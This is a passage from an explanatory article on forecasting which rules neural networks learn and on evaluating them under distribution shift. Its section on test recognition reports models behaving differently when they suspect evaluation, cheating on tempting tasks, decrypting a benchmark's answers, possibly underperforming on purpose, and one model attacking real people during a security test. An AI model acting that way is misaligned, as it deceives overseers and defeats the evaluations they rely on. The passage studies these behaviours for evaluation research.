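The robust rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.18 bits per example, so its total description becomes shorter at 2,000/0.18, or about 11,000 examples. The environment rule takes another 8,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.02 bits per example, so it overtakes the robust rule at 8,000/0.02 = 400,000 examples. The robust rule has the shortest total description only between those two sizes. More data helps up to about 11,000 examples, because the shortcut's mistakes add bits until its total exceeds the robust rule's. Beyond 400,000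 examples, more data does harm because it favors the environment rule, which predicts best on the old reserves but may fail at a new one.

The window would disappear if the robust rule had an excess of 0.17 instead of 0.02, because the predicted rule would then change directly from the shortcut to the environment rule at 50,000 examples. A shortcut with no excess, like those in the previous section, is never replaced.

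An evaluator can move the lower end of the window by changing the data. Photographs from more varied reserves would make the background less reliable. If that raised the shortcut's excess from 0.20 to 0.52, the robust rule would replace the shortcut at 4,000 examples instead of 11,000.

### Pricing a rule by what it costs to learn

Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe a learned rule such as a bird detector. Writing out a network's parameters takes millions of bits, most of which have nothing to do with the rule. *Prequential coding* gives a much smaller figure by adding up the network's loss as it learns.

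Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same untrained network, training procedure and inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction, which takes about one bit if there are two classes. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies of the network on that example. Alice then encodes the second label with the updated network, and so on. Labels that the network already predicts well add very little to the message. At the end, Bob has all the labels and the same trained network as Alice, although she never sent him any parameters.

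The message therefore contains the labels and, implicitly, the network. To separate the two, subtract what the labels would have cost if Alice had used the final network from the start:

L ≈ Σ (loss on example i before training on it − loss of the final network)

A rule's length is the area between the loss curve and its final level, on a graph of the loss against the number of examples. Suppose the loss is 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.6 for the next 100, 0.3 for the next 200 and 0.15 for the next 400, and then levels off at 0.1. The excess over the final level is 90 + 50 + 40 + 20, so the rule's length is about 200 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network needs few examples to learn it.

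In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) encoded the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in about 4,100 bits, or 2% of their uncompressed length. That total includes everything the receiver needs to rebuild a network that gets 99.5% of new digits right.

The result depends on which final loss one subtracts. Suppose the labels are 1,000 coin flips and the network eventually memorizes them. Sending them takes about 1,000 bits. The final network's loss on those same labels is near zero, so subtracting it leaves about 1,000 bits, all of it memorized noise. Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the loss on fresh data, which leaves roughly zero bits, because the network has learned nothing that helps it predict new coin flips. An evaluator who wants to know how many bits a rule takes to describe needs the loss on fresh data, and Marty and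 colleagues also use losses on unseen data.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that the first version is, on average, at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training procedure often produces. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues in the previous section.) The proof needs a condition that can fail if the network underfits, or if it memorizes so thoroughly that its weights practically identify the labels. In their tests, 3 of 99 networks got a negative length, which is impossible for a description. All three had underfit, with accuracy below 25% on the training data.

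A rule's description length also depends on the learner. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-context learning and Occam's razor* that a complete description of the data would have to include the learning algorithm. A badly tuned training procedure learns slowly and makes every rule look longer, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recommends the area under the loss curve only as a crude starting point. But this dependence is partly an advantage, because a forecast about a particular network needs the rule's description length for that network, and prequential coding measures something close to it.

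The evaluator has to choose how to measure a rule's complexity before looking at what the network learned. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical treatment of the idealized predictor of that name, observes that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so can be said to favour simplicity in some sense. The claim that a network learned the simplest rule is therefore empty if the only evidence that the rule is simple is that the network learned it.

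### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their forecasts on small networks that classified handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. Each picture contained up to three clues. The first, the digit's shape, was the robust one. The second was the digit's colour. High digits were red and low digits green in one environment, and the colours were reversed in the other. The third was a watermark, a pattern of black and white pixels down the right-hand edge. Each environment had its own bank of random patterns, so a network that memorized the banks could identify which environment a picture came from.

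The first scenario had no useful watermark, and three quarters of the pictures came from one environment, so colour alone was right 75% of the time. The network could learn either this shortcut or the robust rule of using shape, which was always right but harder to learn.

The researchers designed the second scenario so that the robust rule would eventually lose. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random and coloured the digits to match the flipped labels. A network using only shape could then be right at most 85% of the time, which amounts to about 0.61 excess bits per example. But a network that had learned all 100 watermark patterns could use them to identify the environment, interpret the colour accordingly, and get every label right. It would have no basis for interpreting the colour in an environment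 with unfamiliar watermarks.

To measure each rule's complexity, the researchers made a separate dataset in which they shuffled every clue the rule did not use, then measured the prequential code length of learning from the remaining clues. They retrained the network from scratch at a series of growing dataset sizes, because retraining after every example would take far too long. They also measured partly learned versions of each rule, such as one that picks up only the rough geometry of the digits, since a network with little data might stop there. For each dataset size, they predicted that the network would learn the version with the shortest total code length.

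They then trained new networks on the full pictures and measured which clue each one relied on. One measure was accuracy on test sets where only one clue matched the label. The other was the drop in accuracy after shuffling a single clue among the test pictures. If shuffling the colours lowers a network's accuracy from 95% to 60%, and shuffling the digits lowers it only to 90%, the network relies mainly on colour. The observed switching point is the dataset size at which shuffling one clue starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

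Across all the configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The plotted points also lie close to the line where the two are equal, which rules out forecasts that were all wrong by the same factor. As the formula implies, the networks gave up colour at smaller dataset sizes when it was a noisier guide to the label, and they switched from shape to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns to memorize. In the second scenario, reliance on shape rose to a peak at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as the networks came to rely on watermarks, so past that peak extra data made them less robust.

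The forecasts were less accurate about how the networks switched rules. The candidate rules used separate features, so the theory predicted that a network would drop colour completely at the moment it adopted shape. The trained networks changed over gradually and used both features near the switching point. Rules for real photographs overlap more than these do. A bird classifier might use the bill when it is visible and the background when it isn't, and a list with one entry for bills and one for backgrounds doesn't give the complexity of that combined rule.

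The networks were also tiny and started from random parameters. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, which exposes a network to large amounts of other data first, shortens the description of complex rules because the network already contains some of their parts. In the three-rule example, cutting the robust rule's length from 2,100 bits to 600 would lower the first switch from about 11,000 examples to 2,800. But if pretraining instead cut the environment rule from 10,100 bits to 3,100, that rule would replace the robust rule at 50,000 examples instead of 400,000. An evaluator would need to measure the description lengths again with the pretrained network.

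### When transformers memorize their training tasks

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar theory to *in-context learning* in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A trained network learns in context when it works out a new task from the examples in its input, without any change to its parameters.

In the simplest setting, a task is an urn containing several types of ball in fixed proportions. The researchers generated a set of urns at random and trained a transformer on sequences of draws, with each sequence drawn from a single urn. The transformer had to predict the next ball, which it could do in two ways. A *memorizing predictor* stores the training urns' proportions, estimates which urn the draws probably came from, and uses that urn's proportions. A *generalizing predictor* doesn't use the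 training urns. It counts the balls of each type drawn so far, adds one to each count, and uses the resulting proportions.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%, and 7 of the first 10 draws are red. The first urn is about 22 times as likely as the second to produce those draws, so the memorizing predictor gives a 78% chance of red next. The generalizing predictor gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%. If the urn is one of the two, memorizing does better on average. But if the draws come from a new urn with 50% red balls, the memorizing predictor's estimate will approach 30% as draws accumulate, because the 30% urn matches them better than the 80% urn does, while the generalizing predictor's estimate will approach 50%.

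The other two settings have the same structure. In linear regression, the transformer receives inputs and outputs of an unknown linear function and must predict the next output, either by comparing the function with those from training or by fitting it from scratch. In classification, it must label an item that resembles one earlier in the sequence, either by using the label it memorized in training or by copying the earlier item's label.

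The costs here differ from those in Waterbirds. The generalizing predictor is the intended rule and also the simpler one, since it stays the same length however many tasks there are. The memorizing predictor needs a table of all the training tasks, but it has the lower loss on them. Wurgaft and colleagues express the log-odds that a transformer behaves like the memorizing predictor as

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

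N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is than the generalizing predictor's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The constants α, β and γ describe the network, and the researchers fitted them to its behaviour. If α were 0 and the other two were 1, η would be the difference between two totals of the kind Marty and colleagues compute, converted from bits to natural logarithms. The exponent 1 − α allows for networks that learn less from each further example, and β adjusts how heavily complexity counts. The predicted output is a mixture of the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing predictor's.

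To estimate K, they wrote each predictor as a short Python program, together with any table it needed, ran four standard file compressors on it, and took the size of the smallest compressed file. This takes far less work than prequential coding, but it measures the length of the rules in Python, and a rule that is short in Python may be awkward for a transformer. The fitted β has to compensate for this difference, so the complexity estimates are not entirely independent of the behaviour they are supposed to predict.

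Even so, the formula reproduces a lot with only three constants. The researchers varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 4,096 and examined the transformers at many points during training. They fitted the constants on 80% of these conditions and held back the rest to check the result. In linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average. In the urn setting, the average rank correlation was 0.97, and in classification, the average agreement was 0.92. These scores come from sequences drawn from training tasks. Evaluators care most about predictions on new tasks, which Wurgaft and colleagues list as a next step.

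The formula also accounts for a pattern that other researchers had already found. With a moderate number of tasks, a transformer first learns to generalize and then, after longer training, loses the ability. Early on, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalizing predictor. The first term keeps growing with N and eventually outweighs it. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

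N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the quantity in the brackets would quadruple the training time before the switch. More training tasks raise K_M and tend to shrink ΔL, so the switch should come disproportionately later, and it did. To observe the switch, the researchers had to train for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512, compared with 100,000 for the smaller sets. In these two runs, the transformers moved towards memorizing even more slowly than the formula predicted.

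The training loss does not show when a network switches rules. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a simplified network trained on 10 tasks kept improving on its training data while its loss on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, both losses fell throughout training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening part of the transformer led to more memorizing and a smaller fitted β. A complexity penalty fitted to a small network may therefore overstate how strongly a larger one avoids complex rules.

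*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the same sequence of events differently. It treats the generalizing rule as a rough approximation of the memorizing one, much as a low-degree polynomial can approximate a more complicated curve. On this account, the network is learning the memorizing rule from the start and generalizes along the way because it has not finished fitting. Under both accounts, generalization comes first and then fades. They differ on whether the network holds two competing rules or gradually refines one, and its outputs alone may not be enough to tell which is correct.

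### Looking for the predicted rules inside the network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal mechanisms of a small transformer trained on a related task. Each training sequence came from one of K *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chains had ten possible states. The transformer could memorize the chains or generalize, and in either case it could use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, so there were four candidate strategies.

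The transformer's predictions matched each of the four strategies at different values of K and stages of training. To find which internal connections produced each strategy, the researchers then replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. This left a sparse circuit for each strategy.

The circuit for generalizing from pairs finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and reads off which states followed them. The circuit for memorizing from pairs averages information about all the neighbouring pairs into a summary that identifies the chain, and a later part of the network uses the summary to retrieve that chain's probabilities. When the researchers took the summary from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another, the network made predictions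 for the first chain. This is good evidence that memorizing and generalizing are separate mechanisms in this network, which favours competing rules over gradual refinement. The finding may not apply to the urns, which are a different task.

The study gives less evidence that a complexity penalty causes the switches. With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer went on to memorize and never learned to generalize from pairs. With more, it learned to generalize first. Gibson and colleagues attribute this boundary to a race between the two circuits. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more weight in the output, and therefore more of the training signal, which widens its lead. When they slowed learning in the generalizing circuit alone, the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network a label for the chain it was reading, the boundary rose about tenfold.

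Slowing one circuit's learning does not change the length of a Python program or the loss of a finished rule, so a formula built only from those two quantities would miss the shift unless someone refitted its constants. Prequential code length would do better, because it is longer for rules that the network learns more slowly. But it still predicts only one rule per configuration. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with 94 chains, changing only the random seed, and some soon learned to generalize while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps. For configurations close to a boundary, an evaluator should forecast how runs will split between rules instead of predicting a single rule.

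A second boundary lies at roughly 7,000 chains. Below it, networks that have learned to generalize eventually switch to memorizing, and the switch takes longer as the number of chains approaches the boundary. Gibson and colleagues expect generalization to last indefinitely above the boundary. Observing this directly would take endless training, so they extrapolated from how long the switch took. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network memorized, put the boundary at about 5,000.

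The network's limited capacity probably explains this boundary. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while the network has about 90,000 parameters. In a stripped-down version, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the boundary by a factor of ten. A total-cost formula doesn't include this limit, so it predicts that the network will memorize after enough training whenever memorizing has a lower loss on the training tasks. The candidate list should therefore leave out any rule that the network is too small to carry out.

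We can also predict the right rule without knowing how the network carries it out. When the researchers prevented the transformer from using its lookup circuit, a network with enough capacity could still generalize from pairs using the averaging circuit it otherwise used for memorizing.

### Rules that are not on the list

All of these forecasts choose among rules that someone thought of beforehand, so omitting a rule can make them wrong. The bird example could have a fourth rule, which calls a bird a water bird if it is mostly white or grey. If this rule took 600 bits and had 0.05 excess bits per example, it would have the lowest total from about 3,300 to 50,000 examples. With 20,000 examples, its total would be 1,600 bits, compared with 2,500 for the robust rule and 4,100 for the background shortcut. An evaluator who had listed only the original three rules would forecast the robust rule,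 but the network would learn the fourth and label the park's pigeons as water birds.

Wurgaft and colleagues used a check that can sometimes reveal a rule missing from the candidates. They found the mixture of their two predictors closest to the transformer's outputs and measured the remaining difference. The difference was large early in training. In linear regression, for instance, a transformer may begin by always predicting the average output, which is neither memorizing nor generalizing in their sense. They applied their formula only after the difference had become small.

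The same check would work for birds if the test pictures included some on which the unlisted rule gives a different answer. On photographs from the old reserves, where nearly all the white and grey birds are water birds, a network that goes by plumage colour would give nearly the same answers as one that recognises the birds.

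## Testing a capability on new data

To find out whether a network relies on the bird, the background or the plumage, an evaluator needs pictures on which these rules give different answers. We can measure the evidence from each picture in bits, like a complexity penalty, and so calculate how many pictures would outweigh a preference for the simpler rule.

### How much evidence one item carries

Suppose the shortcut's description is 10 bits shorter than the intended rule's, and the evaluator counts each bit as doubling the odds in the shortcut's favor. Before any testing, the shortcut is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as the intended rule. The evaluator now shows the network a bird on a plain grey background. A network that follows the bird will be right 95% of the time, allowing for occasional mistakes, while one that follows the background can only guess and will be right 50% of the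 time.

A correct answer is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 times as probable under the intended rule, which gives it log₂ 1.9 = 0.926 bits. A wrong answer is ten times as probable under the shortcut, which costs the intended rule log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits. If the intended rule is true, each answer therefore adds on average

0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.322 ≈ 0.71 bits

and about 14 items cancel the advantage. Actual runs will vary. Eleven correct answers in a row are enough, but 13 correct answers and one mistake leave the shortcut ahead by 1.3 bits. Cancelling the advantage also only makes the two rules equally probable. To be 95% sure of the intended rule takes another 4.2 bits, or about 20 items in total.

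The same calculation works for other kinds of picture, if a network following either rule slips 5% of the time:

| Picture | Right if it follows the bird | Right if it follows the background | Average bits per picture | Pictures to cancel 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird | 95% | 95% | 0 | No number is enough |
| Plain background | 95% | 50% | 0.71 | 14 |
| Background contradicts the bird | 95% | 5% | 3.82 | 3 |
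| Random picture from the old source | 95% | 90.5% | 0.19 | 52 |

A thousand ducks on water would leave the odds at 1,024 to 1, because both rules predict the same answers. Random pictures help distinguish the rules only because 5% of them have a mismatched background, and only if the evaluator looks at those pictures separately. A duck on grass is stronger evidence than a duck on grey, because the background rule gets the first wrong but can get the second right by chance.

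The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Fourteen photographs of one duck on one lawn provide much less evidence than photographs of fourteen different birds. The calculation also compares only two rules. If the network gets 75% of the plain-background pictures right, the odds shift towards the shortcut by 0.14 bits per picture. But a network using the shortcut would be guessing on these pictures and would hardly ever score 75% on a large set, so the network is probably using a third rule, such as going by plumage.

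The simpler rule's initial advantage should reflect how reliably description length predicts what a network learns. If the bird rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, counting the full difference gives the simpler rule initial odds of 2²⁰⁰⁰ to 1, and cancelling them would take about 2,800 plain-background pictures. Odds that high would mean that description length almost never predicts the wrong rule. If its predictions fail even one time in a thousand, the advantage should be about 10 bits, however large the difference in length.

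### Building the items

The most informative test items usually break one correlation at a time. If an evaluator changes the background and the species together, either change could have caused a failure. *SpurAudio* (2026) applies this to sound recordings, where a classifier learns each class from one or five examples and may use the background noise as a cue. Accuracy fell when the backgrounds no longer matched, and fell further when test recordings more often shared a background with examples of a different class. The second drop is useful evidence that the classifier relied on background noise, because unfamiliar recordings could explain the first.

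An evaluator who doesn't know which cue to break can hide the part of the input that should matter and train a classifier on the rest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) did this for a task in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Random guessing gets 33.3% right. A classifier given only the second sentence got 61.6%, and one given both got 89.4%, so a score of 60% on this task is no evidence that a model compares the sentences. The items the one-sentence classifier gets wrong are good candidates for a test, since a model that relies on the same cues should fail them too.

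Another approach is to hold out a whole environment, such as one nature reserve. Yu and colleagues give a small example that shows why this works better than a random split. A cause x has variance E², where E differs between environments. The outcome y is x plus noise of variance E², and a side effect z is y plus noise of variance 1. The best slope for predicting y is always 1 from x, but from z it is 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 0.67 when E = 1 and 0.95 when E = 3. A random split puts the same mix of environments in both halves, so a slope fitted to z in one half also works in the other. If the evaluator trains on E = 1 and tests on E = 3, the slope for x still holds but the slope for z is too low.

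Tests on real datasets hold out data from particular wildlife camera locations, hospitals, or picture styles such as sketches. These tests are more realistic than swapping backgrounds, but many things change at once, so failures are harder to explain. Most of the datasets also contain only one kind of shift. Yu and colleagues warn that test data can also leak in through pretraining or through the use of test results to choose the model.

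Evaluators can also keep the parts of a task familiar and change how many there are or how they are combined, as Yang and colleagues did with longer arithmetic expressions and Ge and colleagues did with new combinations of size and colour. For language models, the easiest change is often to reword a familiar puzzle with new names, a different order of clauses, or another number.

### Training networks that disagree

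A method from 2021 used the training data to produce several candidate rules and left the choice between them for later. Networks tend to ignore complicated features when simple ones predict the label equally well. To counter this, the researchers trained a set of similar networks on the same data and penalized them for having similar input gradients, meaning that their answers were sensitive to the same parts of a picture. If two networks both respond to the water in a picture of a bird, their gradients are similar and the penalty is high. If one responds to the water and the other to the bird's bill, the gradients hardly overlap and the penalty is low. The resulting networks all fit the training data, but in different ways.

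The training data can't show which of these networks to use, so the evaluator needs other information, such as pictures from a second environment. But choosing a network takes far fewer labels than training one. Suppose one of 64 networks relies on the bird and the others guess on plain backgrounds. The odds against any particular network are 63 to 1, or about 6 bits, so eight or nine labelled pictures give the right one even odds. The method did well on deliberately biased images and on pictures in new styles. However, the penalty only makes the networks differ from each other, and none of them may rely on the bird.

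### Estimating accuracy with few or no labels

Once someone has taken photographs in the park, the evaluator can try to estimate a network's accuracy on them before an ornithologist labels them. One method uses a graph in which each point is a network, with its accuracy on the old data on one axis and its accuracy on the new data on the other. For many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line after both accuracies go through the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. This pattern is called *accuracy-on-the-line*. If the line slopes upwards, rank transfer is high and ordinary validation picks a good network. But the evaluator needs labels from the new data to fit the line.

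In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured agreement, or how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When the networks' accuracies on old and new data lay on a line, so did their agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. An evaluator can therefore fit a line to the agreements and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data.

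For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. An accuracy of 95% on the old data is 1.645 on the transformed scale. Applying the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 88% on the foggy photographs. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87%. On the datasets where the relationship held, the full method's average error was at most two percentage points.

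The pattern held on six of the eight shifts that Baek and colleagues examined most closely. It broke on images of cancer tissue, where a line explained only 26% of the variance in accuracy, and was weak on wildlife camera pictures, where a line explained 74%. The agreements were also scattered on both datasets, which would have warned an evaluator who had no labels. The matching slopes also seem specific to neural networks, since they did not appear for random forests or other older methods.

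*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) discusses one proposed explanation for the line, which is that weaker models are rarely right about images that stronger models get wrong. Shortcuts can break this pattern. Suppose one network classifies by the background and gets 95% of the old pictures right, while another classifies by the bird and gets 90%. The second network, though weaker on the old pictures, is right about most of the mismatched pictures that the first gets wrong. If half the park pictures are mismatched, the networks' accuracies there will be about 50% and 90%, so their order reverses. The paper also cites evidence that pretrained networks leave the line during fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), because their earlier training covered a much wider range of images.

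Their own method measures how uncertain an ensemble of networks is about each image. They average the networks' class probabilities and compute the entropy of the result, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Averaging this entropy over training gives each image a *confusion score*. They then group images by score to estimate accuracy on new data using only the old labels. Suppose the networks get 95% of low-confusion images and 50% of high-confusion images right. If the share of high-confusion images rises from 20% to 50%, accuracy should fall from 86% to 72.5%.

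This fails when the networks are confidently wrong. Şimşek and colleagues found images of aeroplanes over the sea that the networks consistently labelled as ships, and these images had low confusion scores. Agreement has the same weakness. If every network in the evaluator's collection relies on the background, they will agree about as often on the pictures from the park as on the old ones. The agreement line will then predict no loss of accuracy, even though half the answers are wrong.

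Later tests support this concern. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many methods of predicting accuracy and found that they failed when the shift changed the mix of groups and the training data contained a strong spurious correlation, as in Waterbirds. When the researchers predicted accuracy separately within each class of another image dataset, which removed the strong correlation, agreement ranked the results well, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.92. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes existing methods for relying only on evidence from the model under test, whose predictions become biased under shift. It adds a second, broadly trained model as a reference, which helps only if that model doesn't share the shortcut.

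*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested detectors for cases where models agree on a wrong answer. It measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random case of this kind higher than a random other case, so 0.5 is guessing. With one kind of detector, training on labels from the target data gave 0.82, while training on labels from other datasets gave 0.64, which was worse than the 0.71 from a method without labels.

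Labelling a few photographs from the park is also an easy way to check any estimate. Twenty-five are too few to distinguish 85% accuracy from 90%. But if the bird and background are mismatched in half of them, a network that relies on the background will get about 12 right, and one that relies on the bird will get about 23.

### What one score leaves out

The tests so far measure whether a network is usually right on a new kind of input. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether language models are right every time. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The final set has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but require the same skill. The researchers ran 18 models six times on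 every question.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct, for all four questions in a family. On that score the same models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A single mistake can greatly lower the strict score. Suppose a model answers a family's four questions six times each and makes one mistake. Its ordinary score on the family is 23/24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs of the question it missed, and only five of them avoid the mistake, so its strict score is 33%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Part of the strict-score gap is unrelated to ability, since refusals to answer lowered Opus's strict score by 4.4 points.

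A model with an ordinary score of 97% could have a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, or it could always answer the same 97% of the questions correctly and always fail the rest. In the first case, all 16 answers in a family would be right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions, though not on particular skills. For the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and got the other three right in every run.

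So an evaluator shouldn't conclude from one failed question that a model can't count objects, or from one success that it can do so reliably. All five top models got at least one answer right in every family, so they have all the skills in the exam by a lenient standard but lack some by the strict one. A capability claim needs to specify how often the model must succeed and over what variations. It should also specify the settings, because Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 63% to 80.5% when it reasoned more before answering.

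Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, with a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. By the standard formula for clustered samples, four variants therefore provide as much evidence as 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated questions. Repeating the same question provides less evidence, since about half of the strict-score shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs.

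Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had already failed it, so the exam has a far higher proportion of troublesome questions than ordinary use does. These failure rates therefore don't apply to easy questions in general.

### When the model recognizes the test

Every test has its own mix of questions and its own style, so moving from a test to deployment is a distribution shift, even if the test was designed to measure distribution shift. Language models can often detect this shift. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best.

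The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated for alignment. The same figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

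Suppose the intended rule is "behave well" and the shortcut is "behave well when this looks like a test". Both rules predict good behaviour in a run that the model recognizes as a test, so the result gives no evidence about which one the model follows. If only 4% of runs go unrecognized and each of those gives 0.71 bits of evidence, the average is 0.029 bits per run. Cancelling a 10-bit advantage would then take about 350 runs, instead of the 14 needed if the model recognized none of them as tests.

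That figure counts considering the possibility of a test as recognizing one, which is too simple. A model might raise the possibility just as often in real use, in which case it would not be distinguishing tests from real use. Li and colleagues also note that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so the remaining 4% of runs may include recognition too. Even a model that recognizes a test may behave as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it, and being controllable were only weakly related.

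Evidence is mixed on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding that models' explicit remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice describes as tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line to tell Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57% and 53%.

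Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the test doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

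If a model solves a problem that it recognizes as a test question, it has still shown that it can solve the problem, unless it got the answer some other way. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Failing a recognized test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, since it may have underperformed on purpose.

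To check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, an evaluator can run the same tasks with signs of a test added or removed, treating those signs like the water backgrounds in Waterbirds. If behaviour stays the same, recognition is less of a problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that developers should report this effect. In Anthropic's audits, recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, but cheema found little information on whether it made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

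Researchers can easily add signs of a test to an artificial task, but removing them all is hard, so they also need a comparison with real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on tasks in which an agent meets a warning or restriction and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the agent that it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it the purpose of the test did, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect to an incorrect one.

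## Inferring capabilities from benchmark scores

A language model may have scores on dozens of benchmarks, each with its own format, labelling mistakes and quirks of wording. An evaluator who wants to know how good the model is at maths may therefore have several maths scores, none of them completely trustworthy. A common approach is to look for a few unobserved abilities, called *latent factors*, that would explain the pattern across all the scores, and then use them to predict scores on tests nobody has run yet. Deciding how many factors to allow is a model-selection problem, much like choosing the degree of a polynomial.

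### Factors from a table of scores

Suppose four language models take four tests and get these percentages:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Translation | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In a factor model, each score is the sum of the test's average, each ability multiplied by a *loading*, and an error. The loading is how strongly the test depends on that ability. The error covers whatever is peculiar to one test, such as a confusing answer format.

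Two abilities, maths and language, fit this table exactly if each is either +1 or −1 for every model. The algebra score is then 60 + 20 × maths, geometry is 50 + 10 × maths, translation is 70 + 10 × language, and summarizing is 60 + 20 × language. Model B has +1 for maths and −1 for language. A single ability could fit the maths columns or the language columns, but not both.

We can then use the abilities to predict a missing score. If A, B and C take a new statistics test and get 70, 70 and 50, the only exact fit is 60 + 10 × maths, so D should get 50.

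But a different pair of abilities fits the scores just as well. Let "general ability" be the average of maths and language, and let "maths lean" be half of maths minus language. The algebra score is then 60 + 20 × general + 20 × lean, and the translation score is 70 + 10 × general − 10 × lean. The predictions don't change, including the one for statistics. So we can't tell from the scores whether these models have separate maths and language abilities or one general ability with a lean. Statisticians call switching between such versions *rotation*, and they usually pick the version whose loadings are easiest to interpret.

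### From scores to single questions

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, models single questions instead of whole scores. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

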